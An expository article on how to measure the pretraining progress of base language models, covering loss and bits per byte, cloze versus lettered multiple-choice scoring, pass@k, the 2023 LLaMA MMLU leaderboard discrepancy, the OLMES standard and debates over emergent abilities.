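# Measuring the pretraining progress of base language models: which evaluation protocols work and which mislead

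## What a base model is and how it is scored

A base model is a language model after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict text, and before any tuning to follow instructions or act as an assistant. Chatbots start out as base models. Their developers want to know early how good the base model is, either partway through an expensive training run or from a small trial model built only to help choose between two sets of training data.

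Base models are awkward to measure because many well-known benchmarks are exams, and a base model has not learned to answer in exam format. It may assign high probability to the right fact and still score no better than chance because it does not pick a letter, does not stop writing, or puts the answer in the wrong place. Evaluators have workarounds, but each involves choices about format and how to calculate the score, and every one of those choices has misled someone in practice.

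### Pretraining, checkpoints and post-training

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts with random weights. At each step it receives a batch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training code measures how poorly these probabilities fit the actual next tokens, then adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure in about these terms, and there is little more to it except scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model on 45 trillion tokens in batches of about 100 million, which works out to roughly 450,000 updates.

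During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test like any other model. Comparing checkpoints from different runs can mislead because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each update) late in training, and models improve noticeably when they do. DeepSeek, for example, held the rate steady until 28 trillion tokens and then cut it to a tenth over the next 12 trillion. A checkpoint from before such a cut will look worse than a finished model partly because its learning rate has not yet been lowered. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark built from held-out text, therefore recommends matching checkpoints by the share of the run completed.

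Post-training is everything developers do to the base model after pretraining. It consists mainly of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on prompts with good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

Without that second stage, a language model continues text instead of answering it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, learned to predict the next word on internet pages. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) pointed out that this objective differs from carrying out a user's task. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," it produced more prompts of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. GPT-3 was doing what it was trained to do, since a line like that on a web page plausibly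 belongs to a list of similar lines.

A base model's behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to what pretraining has put into it, as a comparison from 2022 shows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that people OpenAI hired to compare outputs preferred those of InstructGPT, a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Tuned models kept their advantage even when GPT-3 got a prompt with worked examples. OpenAI suggested that tuning had mostly "unlocked" abilities already present in GPT-3, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Tuning probably does more than unlock existing abilities today, as DeepSeek's 2026 report shows scores on coding tasks still climbing as reinforcement learning continues.

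### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The most direct test of a text predictor is how well it predicts text that it has not seen. Take a text of $T$ tokens, $t_1$ to $t_T$. The loss, also known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy, is the average negative log probability that the model gives to each actual next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better, and the unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". To use invented numbers, suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative logs are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average is 2.30 nats per token.

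Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here it comes to 10. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among ten tokens.

Both numbers are averages per token, and that causes trouble as soon as two models use different tokenizers. A tokenizer with a large vocabulary cuts a text into fewer, longer pieces, and a longer piece is usually harder to guess. The standard remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text itself. If the text takes up $B$ bytes (a plain English letter is one byte), then

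$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

where dividing by $\ln 2$ turns nats into bits. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this form to compare models on the held-out texts from the training of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

A model with a higher loss per token can still predict text better if its tokens are longer. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, while model B has a loss of 2.2 nats per token and its tokens average 5.5 bytes. Model A has the lower loss and the lower perplexity (7.4 against 9.0). On a text of 99,000 bytes, however, A makes 22,000 predictions with a total loss of 44,000 nats, while B makes 18,000 with a total loss of 39,600 nats. That is 0.64 bits per byte for A and 0.58 for B, about 10% lower.

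Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. Greene measured how far pretrained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family could compress English news articles published after the models' release. The 0.6-billion-parameter model compressed them to 0.80 bits per byte and the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.60, while the ordinary compression program gzip reached 3.03. The larger model compressed *Finnegans Wake* to 1.87. The scores differed far more between texts than between models, so a figure in bits per byte means little unless the reader knows which text was compressed.

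Magnusson and colleagues call the conversion to bytes a partial fix and prefer to give all the models under comparison the same vocabulary where possible. They also found that one model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlapped with it in subject. The two collections had been processed differently, and the model had been trained on only one of the resulting formatting styles. A gap in scientific knowledge can't explain so large a difference. Long documents raise a smaller problem. If the evaluator splits a document into separate windows, the model has to predict the first tokens of each window with almost no context, which favours models that can take longer windows.

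### Three ways to test a base model

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reduces nearly all testing of language models to three operations, based on years of maintaining a widely used evaluation library. An evaluator can measure the model's loss on held-out text, compare the likelihoods it assigns to answers supplied in advance, or let it write an answer and have a program check it.

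Developers commonly score the same base model in three ways. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports scores from likelihood comparisons on multiple-choice sets such as MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible continuation of a passage. It reports scores from written answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, it reports bits per byte.

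In the likelihood method, the evaluator appends each candidate answer to the prompt, runs the model once over the whole string, and adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Biderman and colleagues recommend this method for small models and base models because the model never has to write anything. However, a model that can pick a good answer out of four may not be able to produce one. Scoring written answers is closer to how people use these systems, but any problem the model has with writing can then affect the score.

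Computing likelihoods or loss requires the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide to outside users. For this reason, DeepSeek's 2026 report compares bits per byte only among DeepSeek's own base models.

### One question scored four ways

An evaluator can turn likelihoods into a choice in more than one way. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question from a test of common sense: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The right answer is a whirlpool bath, and the other options are a coffee cup, a cup and a puddle.

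In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:", and the evaluator scores the full text of each option. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator scores only the four letters. The log probabilities below are invented but plausible.

| | Coffee cup (A) | Whirlpool bath (B) | Cup (C) | Puddle (D) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
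| Cloze, raw log probability | −9.0 | −13.5 | −6.0 | −7.5 | Cup |
| Length in characters | 10 | 14 | 3 | 6 | |
| Cloze, divided by length | −0.90 | −0.96 | −2.00 | −1.25 | Coffee cup |
| Log probability without the question | −9.5 | −18.0 | −7.0 | −9.0 | |
| Cloze, corrected for that | +0.5 | +4.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 | Whirlpool bath |
| Lettered, log probability of the letter | −1.55 | −1.50 | −1.45 | −1.25 | Puddle |

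One model, one question, four answers. Raw scoring picks "Cup" because it is short and common: each extra token can only lower the total. Dividing by length removes most of that penalty, and then "Coffee cup" edges ahead, since its second word is easy to guess from its first. (Some evaluators divide by the number of tokens or bytes instead of characters.)

The correction in the fifth row subtracts the log probability of the same answer after a neutral prompt that leaves out the question, such as "Answer:" alone. The difference, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raised the answer's probability. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so its raw score is very low, but the question made it $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, times more likely. In the lettered row, the model has barely learned what the letters are for. Its four probabilities lie between 0.21 and 0.29, and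 D's lead isn't meaningful.

Rare wording can make a correct answer less probable than a wrong one. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

The correction works best on some benchmarks but not on others. The same researchers found that, on the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% with raw scoring to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, it gave only 53.5%, while dividing by length in tokens gave 77.2%. On the easier half of ARC, a collection of school science questions, raw scoring beat both. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tried four rules on 15 base models for *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests. Dividing by length in characters gave the highest accuracy for all 15 on HellaSwag, and the correction did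 so for all 15 on OpenBookQA. *OLMES* therefore fixes one rule for each benchmark, which seems sensible, because if a developer picked the best rule for each new model, the scores would partly reflect that choice.

The choice between cloze and lettered formats has larger effects, which depend on how strong the model is. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on the harder half of ARC in both formats. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% in the cloze format and 25.9% in the lettered one, where guessing would give about 25%. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the cloze format and 72.4% in the lettered one, so its measured lead over Falcon was 9.9 points in the first and 46.5 in the second. Gu and colleagues found that the more useful format also changed during a single training run of an earlier Olmo model with 7 billion parameters. Its lettered MMLU score stayed at the level of guessing until about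 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already giving a useful signal. Later the cloze score levelled off and the lettered score became more informative. Under their standard, both formats are run and the better result is kept.

In a hybrid format, the prompt lists the options but the evaluator scores their full text, so the model has the alternatives in context without having to use letters.

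Accuracy is a coarse measure in any of these formats because it records only whether an answer is right or wrong. Suppose more training raises the log-probability of "Whirlpool bath" from −13.5 to −11.5, a more than sevenfold increase in probability, and leaves the other options unchanged. "Cup" still has the highest raw score, so accuracy under raw scoring stays at 0, while accuracy under scoring by length jumps from 0 to 1. Some evaluators therefore report the probability of the correct answer, called the answer probability, which captures the gradual change.

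### Few-shot prompts and chance level

Evaluators often put solved examples before the question. A prompt with five examples is called 5-shot, one with none is 0-shot, and few-shot is the general term. The examples show a base model what form the answer should take, as an instruction would for a tuned model. After five questions that each end in a single letter, the most natural continuation of a sixth is a single letter. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for using cloze scoring, which can work without examples, whereas the lettered format typically needs them.

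The practice is still standard. The base-model results in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* use no examples for HellaSwag, 5 for a harder version of MMLU, 8 for GSM8K and 25 for a test of short factual questions. The examples need to be chosen with some care. Gu and colleagues selected theirs by hand, partly to avoid sets in which four of the five answers are A, since a model can pick up that pattern instead of the task.

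Every multiple-choice score also has a floor. The chance level is what random guessing would earn: 25% with four options, 50% with two. Scores on different tests are hard to compare until one subtracts it. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give the usual formula. With score $y$ and chance level $b$, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled score is

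$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{y-b}{1-b}\right)$$

When accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, 40% on a four-option test and 60% on a two-option test both become 0.20. Small changes near chance can be noise. Pure guessing on 1,000 four-option questions usually scores between about 22% and 28%, so a checkpoint that moves from 25% to 27% may not have improved.

### Written answers and pass@k

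When the model writes its own answer, a program has to check whether it is right. For arithmetic and factual questions, the program usually uses exact match. It extracts the answer from the text, standardizes it and compares it with the reference. For code, the program runs what the model wrote against a set of tests.

Sampling from a model gives different text each time, so one attempt may undersell it. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. They drew $n = 200$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

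$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. If 10 of 200 samples are correct, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 41% and pass@100 is 99.9%. On HumanEval's 164 problems Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

Pass@1 is close to what a user gets. Pass@100 shows whether the model can produce a correct solution even occasionally, which is arguably the more interesting fact about a base model, since later training may make a rare success common. But a high pass@100 helps a user only if something can pick out the correct sample, and a user without a set of tests cannot do that. Both scores also depend on the sampling settings. Chen and colleagues found that one model did best on pass@1 at a low temperature, which keeps the samples close to the most probable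 text, and best on pass@100 at a much higher one, which makes them more varied.

### What exams for tuned models take for granted

People who write benchmarks for tuned models rely on at least four skills that have little to do with the subject of the exam.

The model has to follow an instruction, and GPT-3's reply about the moon landing shows what can happen when it does not. It has to match each answer option to its letter and then produce the right letter. It also has to stop when the answer is complete. Codex would finish a function and go on to write more, so Chen and colleagues had to cut its output wherever a new definition, comment or print statement began. Finally, the model has to give the answer in a set form. If the checking program searches for a number after the words "The answer is", a model that ends with "so she has eighteen left" scores zero.

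A failure in any of these lowers the final score just as a lack of knowledge would. Biderman and colleagues make this complaint about the programs that extract answers, arguing that nobody can separate following the format from correctness unless the evaluator publishes the code or the model's outputs. Learning the format can also be mistaken for gaining knowledge. When the score on questions answered by letter starts to climb in the middle of a training run, some of the rise may come from learning to use letters rather than from learning chemistry or law.

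Solved examples in the prompt help with all four skills but do not guarantee any of them. Cloze scoring and loss on held-out text avoid the problem almost entirely, but they measure something further from what users want.

### What "tracking progress" can mean

A developer who says that a benchmark tracks pretraining progress may be making any of three claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and a protocol can work for one and fail for another, so it makes little sense to call a protocol good or bad without saying which claim it is meant to support.

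The most limited claim about a score is that it rises as a single run improves. This is also the easiest claim to check, because later checkpoints of a healthy run should normally be better than earlier ones. Qian and colleagues check it with a rank correlation between tokens seen and score. Lettered MMLU failed this test for the first 400 billion tokens of the Olmo run, and cloze MMLU passed.

To choose a training recipe, a developer with several candidate datasets trains a small proxy model on each, then trains the large model on the dataset that scored best. This requires the ranking of the recipes to hold at the larger scale. Scores could rise smoothly in every small run and still put the recipes in the wrong order for a large one. The order is not always stable even at one size. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters, each on a different dataset, and ranked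 them on eight common benchmarks. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the rankings on the same benchmark correlated at only 0.51 on average.

The most ambitious claim about a base model's score is that it predicts the model's quality after post-training. Developers usually care about this most, and Gu and colleagues offer their standard partly as a guide to a model's potential before anyone tunes it. The claim is also the hardest to establish, because post-training adds the exam skills a base model lacks and can also make it worse at some tasks. OpenAI, for example, found that tuning GPT-3 only on customers' tasks made it worse at some academic ones.

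DeepSeek's V4-Pro base model beats its smaller, newer V4.1-Flash base model on 12 of 16 text benchmarks. Yet V4.1-Flash has lower bits per byte on all of DeepSeek's private held-out sets, which consist of internal documents, unpublished code and academic material. The paper *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* takes the lower figure as a sign of greater potential as a base model. That may well be right, at least for work that resembles those texts. But neither measure can settle which model would be better after tuning. That would require giving both models the same post-training and comparing the results.

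## How LLaMA 65B got several different MMLU scores

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used MMLU as one of its four tests. LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, ranked first, but the leaderboard's software gave it an MMLU score of 48.8%, far below the score in Meta's paper. Users complained in a thread on the site, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, where one of them said the correct score was 63.7%.

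Hugging Face investigated the gap in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, running eight base models through three programs for MMLU. The first was the original code, written by the UC Berkeley researchers who created the test. Meta had used an adapted copy of it. The second was part of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The leaderboard used the third, the LM Evaluation Harness, a library from the non-profit lab EleutherAI.

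### What each program compared

The programs differed much more in their scoring than in their prompts. They used the same questions and nearly the same prompt: five solved examples, the new question, four options marked A to D, and the word "Answer:". The original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject, while the harness left that out and put "Choices:" before the options.

The original code picked the most probable of the four answer letters as the next token, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. HELM took the model's most probable next token from the whole vocabulary and gave a point only if it was the correct letter. The January 2023 version of the harness scored each complete answer (the letter followed by the full text of the option) by summing the log probabilities of its tokens.

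The same probabilities can produce three different answers. In an invented example, suppose A is correct, and after "Answer:" the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "The", 0.28 to "A" and 0.22 to "B". The original code compares only the letters, so it picks A and gives a point. HELM takes "The" and gives no point. For the harness, suppose also that the text of option A is 12 tokens long, that of B is 5, and the model copies each token with probability 0.95. The total log-probability is $\ln 0.28 + 12\ln 0.95 = -1.89$ for A and $\ln 0.22 + 5\ln 0.95 = -1.77$ for B, so the harness picks B. It would pick A if the totals were divided by the number of tokens, an option evaluators could switch on or off.

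These are the scores Hugging Face got, in percent:

| Base model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

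The original code and HELM give nearly the same results, probably because five solved examples are enough to stop most models from starting an answer with "The". The harness ranks the models differently. Falcon-40B leads LLaMA 65B by 3.9 points under the harness, but under the original code it trails by 7.8 points and also falls behind LLaMA 30B. Falcon-7B drops from fifth of eight under the harness to last under the original code. Hugging Face pointed out that a team that had reproduced LLaMA 65B perfectly and then tested it with the harness would have concluded that the training had failed.

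The strong models may have lost points for more than one reason. The harness prompt listed the options, so a model that copied them perfectly would have scored the same as under letter scoring. Small losses on each copied token presumably added up, as in the example above. One user in the thread also blamed a fault in how the harness tokenized text for LLaMA models, and said that a later version raised those models' scores by about 5 points on average. Some of the 15-point gap may therefore have come from a bug.

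EleutherAI's contributors rewrote the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. This settled the dispute, but the rewrite also removed the only one of the three programs whose scores distinguished the weakest models from random guessing.

### Letters as a separate skill

RedPajama, GPT-NeoX and Falcon-7B score 25% to 28% when they have to choose a letter, about the same as guessing. They score 33% to 35% when the scoring includes the answer text as well as the letter. The models had learned some of the material, but their choice of letter didn't reflect it.

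*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) splits the lettered task into two steps. Asked the colour of corn, the model has to arrive at "yellow" and then map "yellow" to the letter A. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) had already named the mapping step "multiple choice symbol binding" and reported that models vary greatly in how well they do it. A base model might learn this step late because few documents contain a list of lettered options followed by a bare letter, whereas statements about yellow corn can turn up in any kind of text.

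The best evidence on when models acquire the skill comes from Gu and colleagues, who ran their 15 base models through MMLU in both formats. A selection, in percent:

| Base model | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
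| Llama2-13B | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 66.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8 | 60.7 |

Eight of the 15 models score between 25% and 30% with letters and between 31% and 42% in the cloze format. The other seven all score higher with letters. For the first eight, the lettered test is close to useless. Pythia-1B scores slightly higher on it than Pythia-6.7B, while the larger model is 6.6 points ahead on the cloze test.

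Parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a model has learned to answer with letters. StableLM2 has learned to do so with 1.6 billion parameters, while Falcon has not with 7 billion. In a longer list of 40 models, Qwen2-0.5B scores 45.3% with letters despite having only half a billion parameters. The number of training tokens doesn't determine it either. The later Olmo model began to learn the format at about 400 billion tokens, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an attempt to build a fully open search agent, reports 49.3% on lettered MMLU for a base model with 3.3 billion parameters after 283 billion tokens. The composition of the training data must matter a good deal.

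The two OLMo models show how badly this can distort a comparison. They are the same size, but OLMo-7B-0424 is newer and has an improved training recipe. It scores 1.9 points higher than the older model in the cloze format and 26.1 points higher with letters, and much of the larger gap could come from the letter format itself.

But the cloze figure probably understates the gain, because cloze scores flatten out for strong models. On the harder half of ARC, Llama3-70B gets 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format. Its error rate is nearly five times as high with cloze, which was supposed to be the easier format, partly because a model can't make sense of an option such as "none of the above" without seeing the alternatives. We can't tell from these two numbers how much of the 26 points was knowledge.

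The crossover also comes at different points on different benchmarks. Llama2-7B already does slightly better with letters on MMLU, but on the easier half of ARC it gets 70.6% with letters and 84.0% without. On HellaSwag, where the cloze version amounts to ordinary text prediction, it gets 41.4% with letters and 78.9% without. Of the 40 models, only Qwen2.5-72B did better with letters on all ten benchmarks that Gu and colleagues used.

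### The OLMES standard

The confusion continued after the harness was repaired, because other benchmarks had the same problem. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on the harder half of ARC and found Llama3-8B at 60.2% on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's own documentation. Both were "25-shot" results, but the leaderboard used the cloze format and Meta used the lettered one. Llama3-8B beat the older Llama2-13B by 0.8 points on the leaderboard and by 11 points in Meta's results. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a related problem with MMLU, where outside researchers measured 65.2% for a Gemini model that Google reported at 71.8%. Developers often published too little about their prompts for anyone to find out why the scores differed.

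OLMES was meant to prevent this by specifying every choice an evaluator would otherwise make. It prescribes the exact prompt wording and five fixed, hand-picked examples for each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It also sets how to score the cloze version of each. For five benchmarks, including MMLU, it divides each answer's log probability by the answer's length in characters. For three whose correct answers are often oddly worded, it corrects for how probable the answer is without the question. For the remaining two, it uses raw log probabilities. Evaluators run each model on every benchmark in both formats and report the higher score.

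Some of OLMES's prescriptions are very detailed. For instance, it puts a space before each option's letter because most tokenizers use different tokens for an "A" at the start of a line and an "A" after a space. Without the extra space, the letter in the list of options would be a different token from the one the model has to produce after "Answer:".

Qian and colleagues, the Oslo group, object that OLMES makes these choices by convention and by the accuracy they yield, without explicitly testing how good the resulting signal is. This is only partly fair, because Gu and colleagues justify using two formats by the signal each gives at different stages of training, and they sometimes reject a choice that would raise accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing by length raised several models' scores, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no", so they didn't do it. Still,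 OLMES chooses between formats by taking the higher score, which isn't always the more informative one.

The Oslo group's results support this. They judged formats by how steadily scores rose during training, how far scores were from chance and how stable the ranking of models was. When they compared evaluation setups that differed only in format, cloze did better in 76% of comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters and in 61% for three models with 7 to 9 billion. The lettered format's share rose from 20% to 38%. The lettered format therefore improves with scale, as Gu and colleagues found, but it may remain a worse measure for some time after it starts to give higher scores than cloze. This evidence is tentative because it includes only three larger models and tests in two languages, Finnish and Norwegian.

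Another drawback of keeping the higher score is that it can compare models on different formats, as the MMLU table shows. StableLM2-1.6B beats Falcon-7B by 12.4 points when models answer with letters and loses by 5.0 in the cloze format. OLMES reports Falcon's cloze score, 42.1%, and StableLM2's lettered score, 40.4%. Neither format alone gives Falcon that 1.7-point lead. The rule is a reasonable compromise for publishing scores of finished models, and far better than what came before it. A developer following a single run would do better to plot both curves, since the maximum of the two will bend upward when the model learns to answer with letters.

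### Which changes of prompt reorder a leaderboard

If choosing a letter is a fragile skill, small changes to the letters should change a ranking more than small changes elsewhere in the prompt. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested seven base models and four tuned models under more than 22 variations, mostly on MMLU. The published scores show how many of the 55 possible pairs of these 11 models changed order in each case.

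Switching from letters to cloze scoring reversed 13 pairs. Keeping the format but replacing A, B, C and D with rare symbols such as "œ" and "§" reversed 10. Deleting the subject's name from the instructions reversed one, and ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" reversed two. Replacing the solved examples with trivial questions also had little effect. Gu and colleagues likewise found only small changes when they reworded their prompts and changed three of the five examples for five models. The average over the variants was never more than 1.4 points from the original score.

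Yi-6B, a base model from the Chinese company 01.AI, changed rank the most. It came third when the answer choices were labeled with letters, seventh with rare symbols and eighth in the cloze format, where it lost 18.7 points and Llama2-7B lost 1.0. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that Yi-6B had overfitted to the style of the benchmark, but they could not check because its training data is not public. It may instead have been unusually good at answering with letters for its size.

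The most revealing experiment put every correct answer in the same position. Llama2-7B scored 66.4% when the answers were all at A and 23.4% when they were all at D. Its normal score of 41.8% was the lowest of the 11 models, but putting all the answers at A made it the highest. The model evidently tended to choose A regardless of the question. Yi-6B scored between 58.6% and 64.4% wherever the answers were placed. The chat version of Llama2-7B had a similar bias towards B, so tuning did not remove the problem.

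This is a difficulty for OLMES. Gu and colleagues argued that a model that favours one letter would generally do better in the cloze format, so OLMES would discard its lettered score. But Llama2-7B does slightly better with letters on MMLU, so OLMES keeps its lettered score. Gu and colleagues also considered running every question with its options in several orders, but decided that the gain in robustness did not justify the computing time. The extra computing time might be justified for a checkpoint near the crossover, because a score that depends on the answer's position is a sign that the model has only partly learned the format.

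Alzahrani and colleagues recommend the hybrid format, which lists the options but scores their full text. Their evidence is decent. Shuffling the options reversed the order of 12 pairs of models under letter scoring and, by their tables, 6 under hybrid scoring. But they ran the shuffling tests on only three subjects, about 300 questions, where a score can easily be off by 3 points by chance, and several of the models were closer together than that. They also concede that hybrid scoring is not fully robust. It also lowers scores, with Llama2-70B falling from 65.4% to 55.1% on the whole of MMLU.

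### Conventions since 2025

Nobody chooses between LLaMA and Falcon any more, but the problem persists because developers still base decisions on small proxy models and early checkpoints, many of which are as weak as the models at the bottom of the 2023 table.

Reports on base models in 2025 and 2026 still don't share a convention. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's second generation of Olmo models, follows OLMES and keeps the better of the two formats. *Project Greenhouse* uses five examples and picks the most probable letter, both for MMLU and for MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), a study of how to weight different kinds of pretraining data, uses no examples on MMLU and compares the probabilities of the answer texts, adjusted for length. Its MMLU scores therefore can't be compared with those in *Project Greenhouse*. The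 study's researchers sensibly reran the older Qwen1.5 base models under their own protocol instead of copying published figures.

Papers agree more that base and tuned models need different treatment. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, uses cloze scoring per byte for base models and written answers for tuned ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives base models plain text and fine-tuned models the chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, and warns against mixing the two configurations. For multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood, it uses plain text even for the fine-tuned models, because the template pushes a model into acting as an assistant and makes comparisons unfair.

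Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, choose the scoring method by task. For their base model, which has 3 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens, they score MMLU by comparing the likelihoods of the candidate answers, but have the model generate its answers for MMLU-Pro and the mathematics and programming tests. They also ran MMLU both ways on other developers' base models. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-3B were 0.2 points apart when scored by likelihood, but their order reversed and the gap grew to 2.9 points when they had to write out their reasoning before answering.

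A swing of 3.1 points is small compared with the score differences in the 2023 dispute, but it reversed the ranking. Qin and colleagues attribute it to how many questions and answers each model saw in pretraining, since such data teaches a model to produce answers as well as recognize them. They did not test this explanation by retraining either model. They recommend evaluating base models under both protocols and reporting large differences between the results instead of treating them as noise.

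## Sudden jumps in benchmark scores and forecasts from loss

Lettered MMLU scores stay near chance for a long stretch of training and then climb. Researchers had already seen this pattern when comparing finished models of different sizes on MMLU and many other tasks. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and concluded that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted such an ability.

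They measure scale mainly by training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. On a test of simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the 13-billion-parameter model, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs. On MMLU, three families of models did no better than guessing when trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs, but did far better at 3 to 5 × 10²³.

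If this is right, it's a problem for anyone who relies on small trial runs. When every small run scores at chance, the benchmark can't be used to rank them or to judge whether a large run would be worth paying for.

Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring method might be producing the jumps. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks, and found that the loss was already improving among small models whose scores had not moved. They still thought the scoring method explained only part of the pattern. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right, and the falling loss did not indicate the scale at which the score would rise.

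### All ten tokens correct

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method explains most of the claimed jumps. Suppose the correct answer is $n$ tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact match gives a point only if all of them are right, which happens with probability $p^n$. For a ten-token answer:

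| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token (nats) | Exact match | Wrong tokens expected out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 34.9% | 1 |

The step from 0.5 to 0.7 is the largest improvement in the table, but it raises the exact-match score by less than 3 points. The step from 0.8 to 0.9 is half as large and adds 24 points. A developer who plotted only exact match would see almost no change and then a sudden jump.

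Small test sets make the jump look even sharper, because a low score often shows up as zero on them. A model with a true score of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of a real answer are not independent, but when they tested the formula on OpenAI's models, accuracy fell with answer length roughly as it predicts. They had models of four sizes from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped with scale. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and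 found that even under exact match the small models scored above chance.

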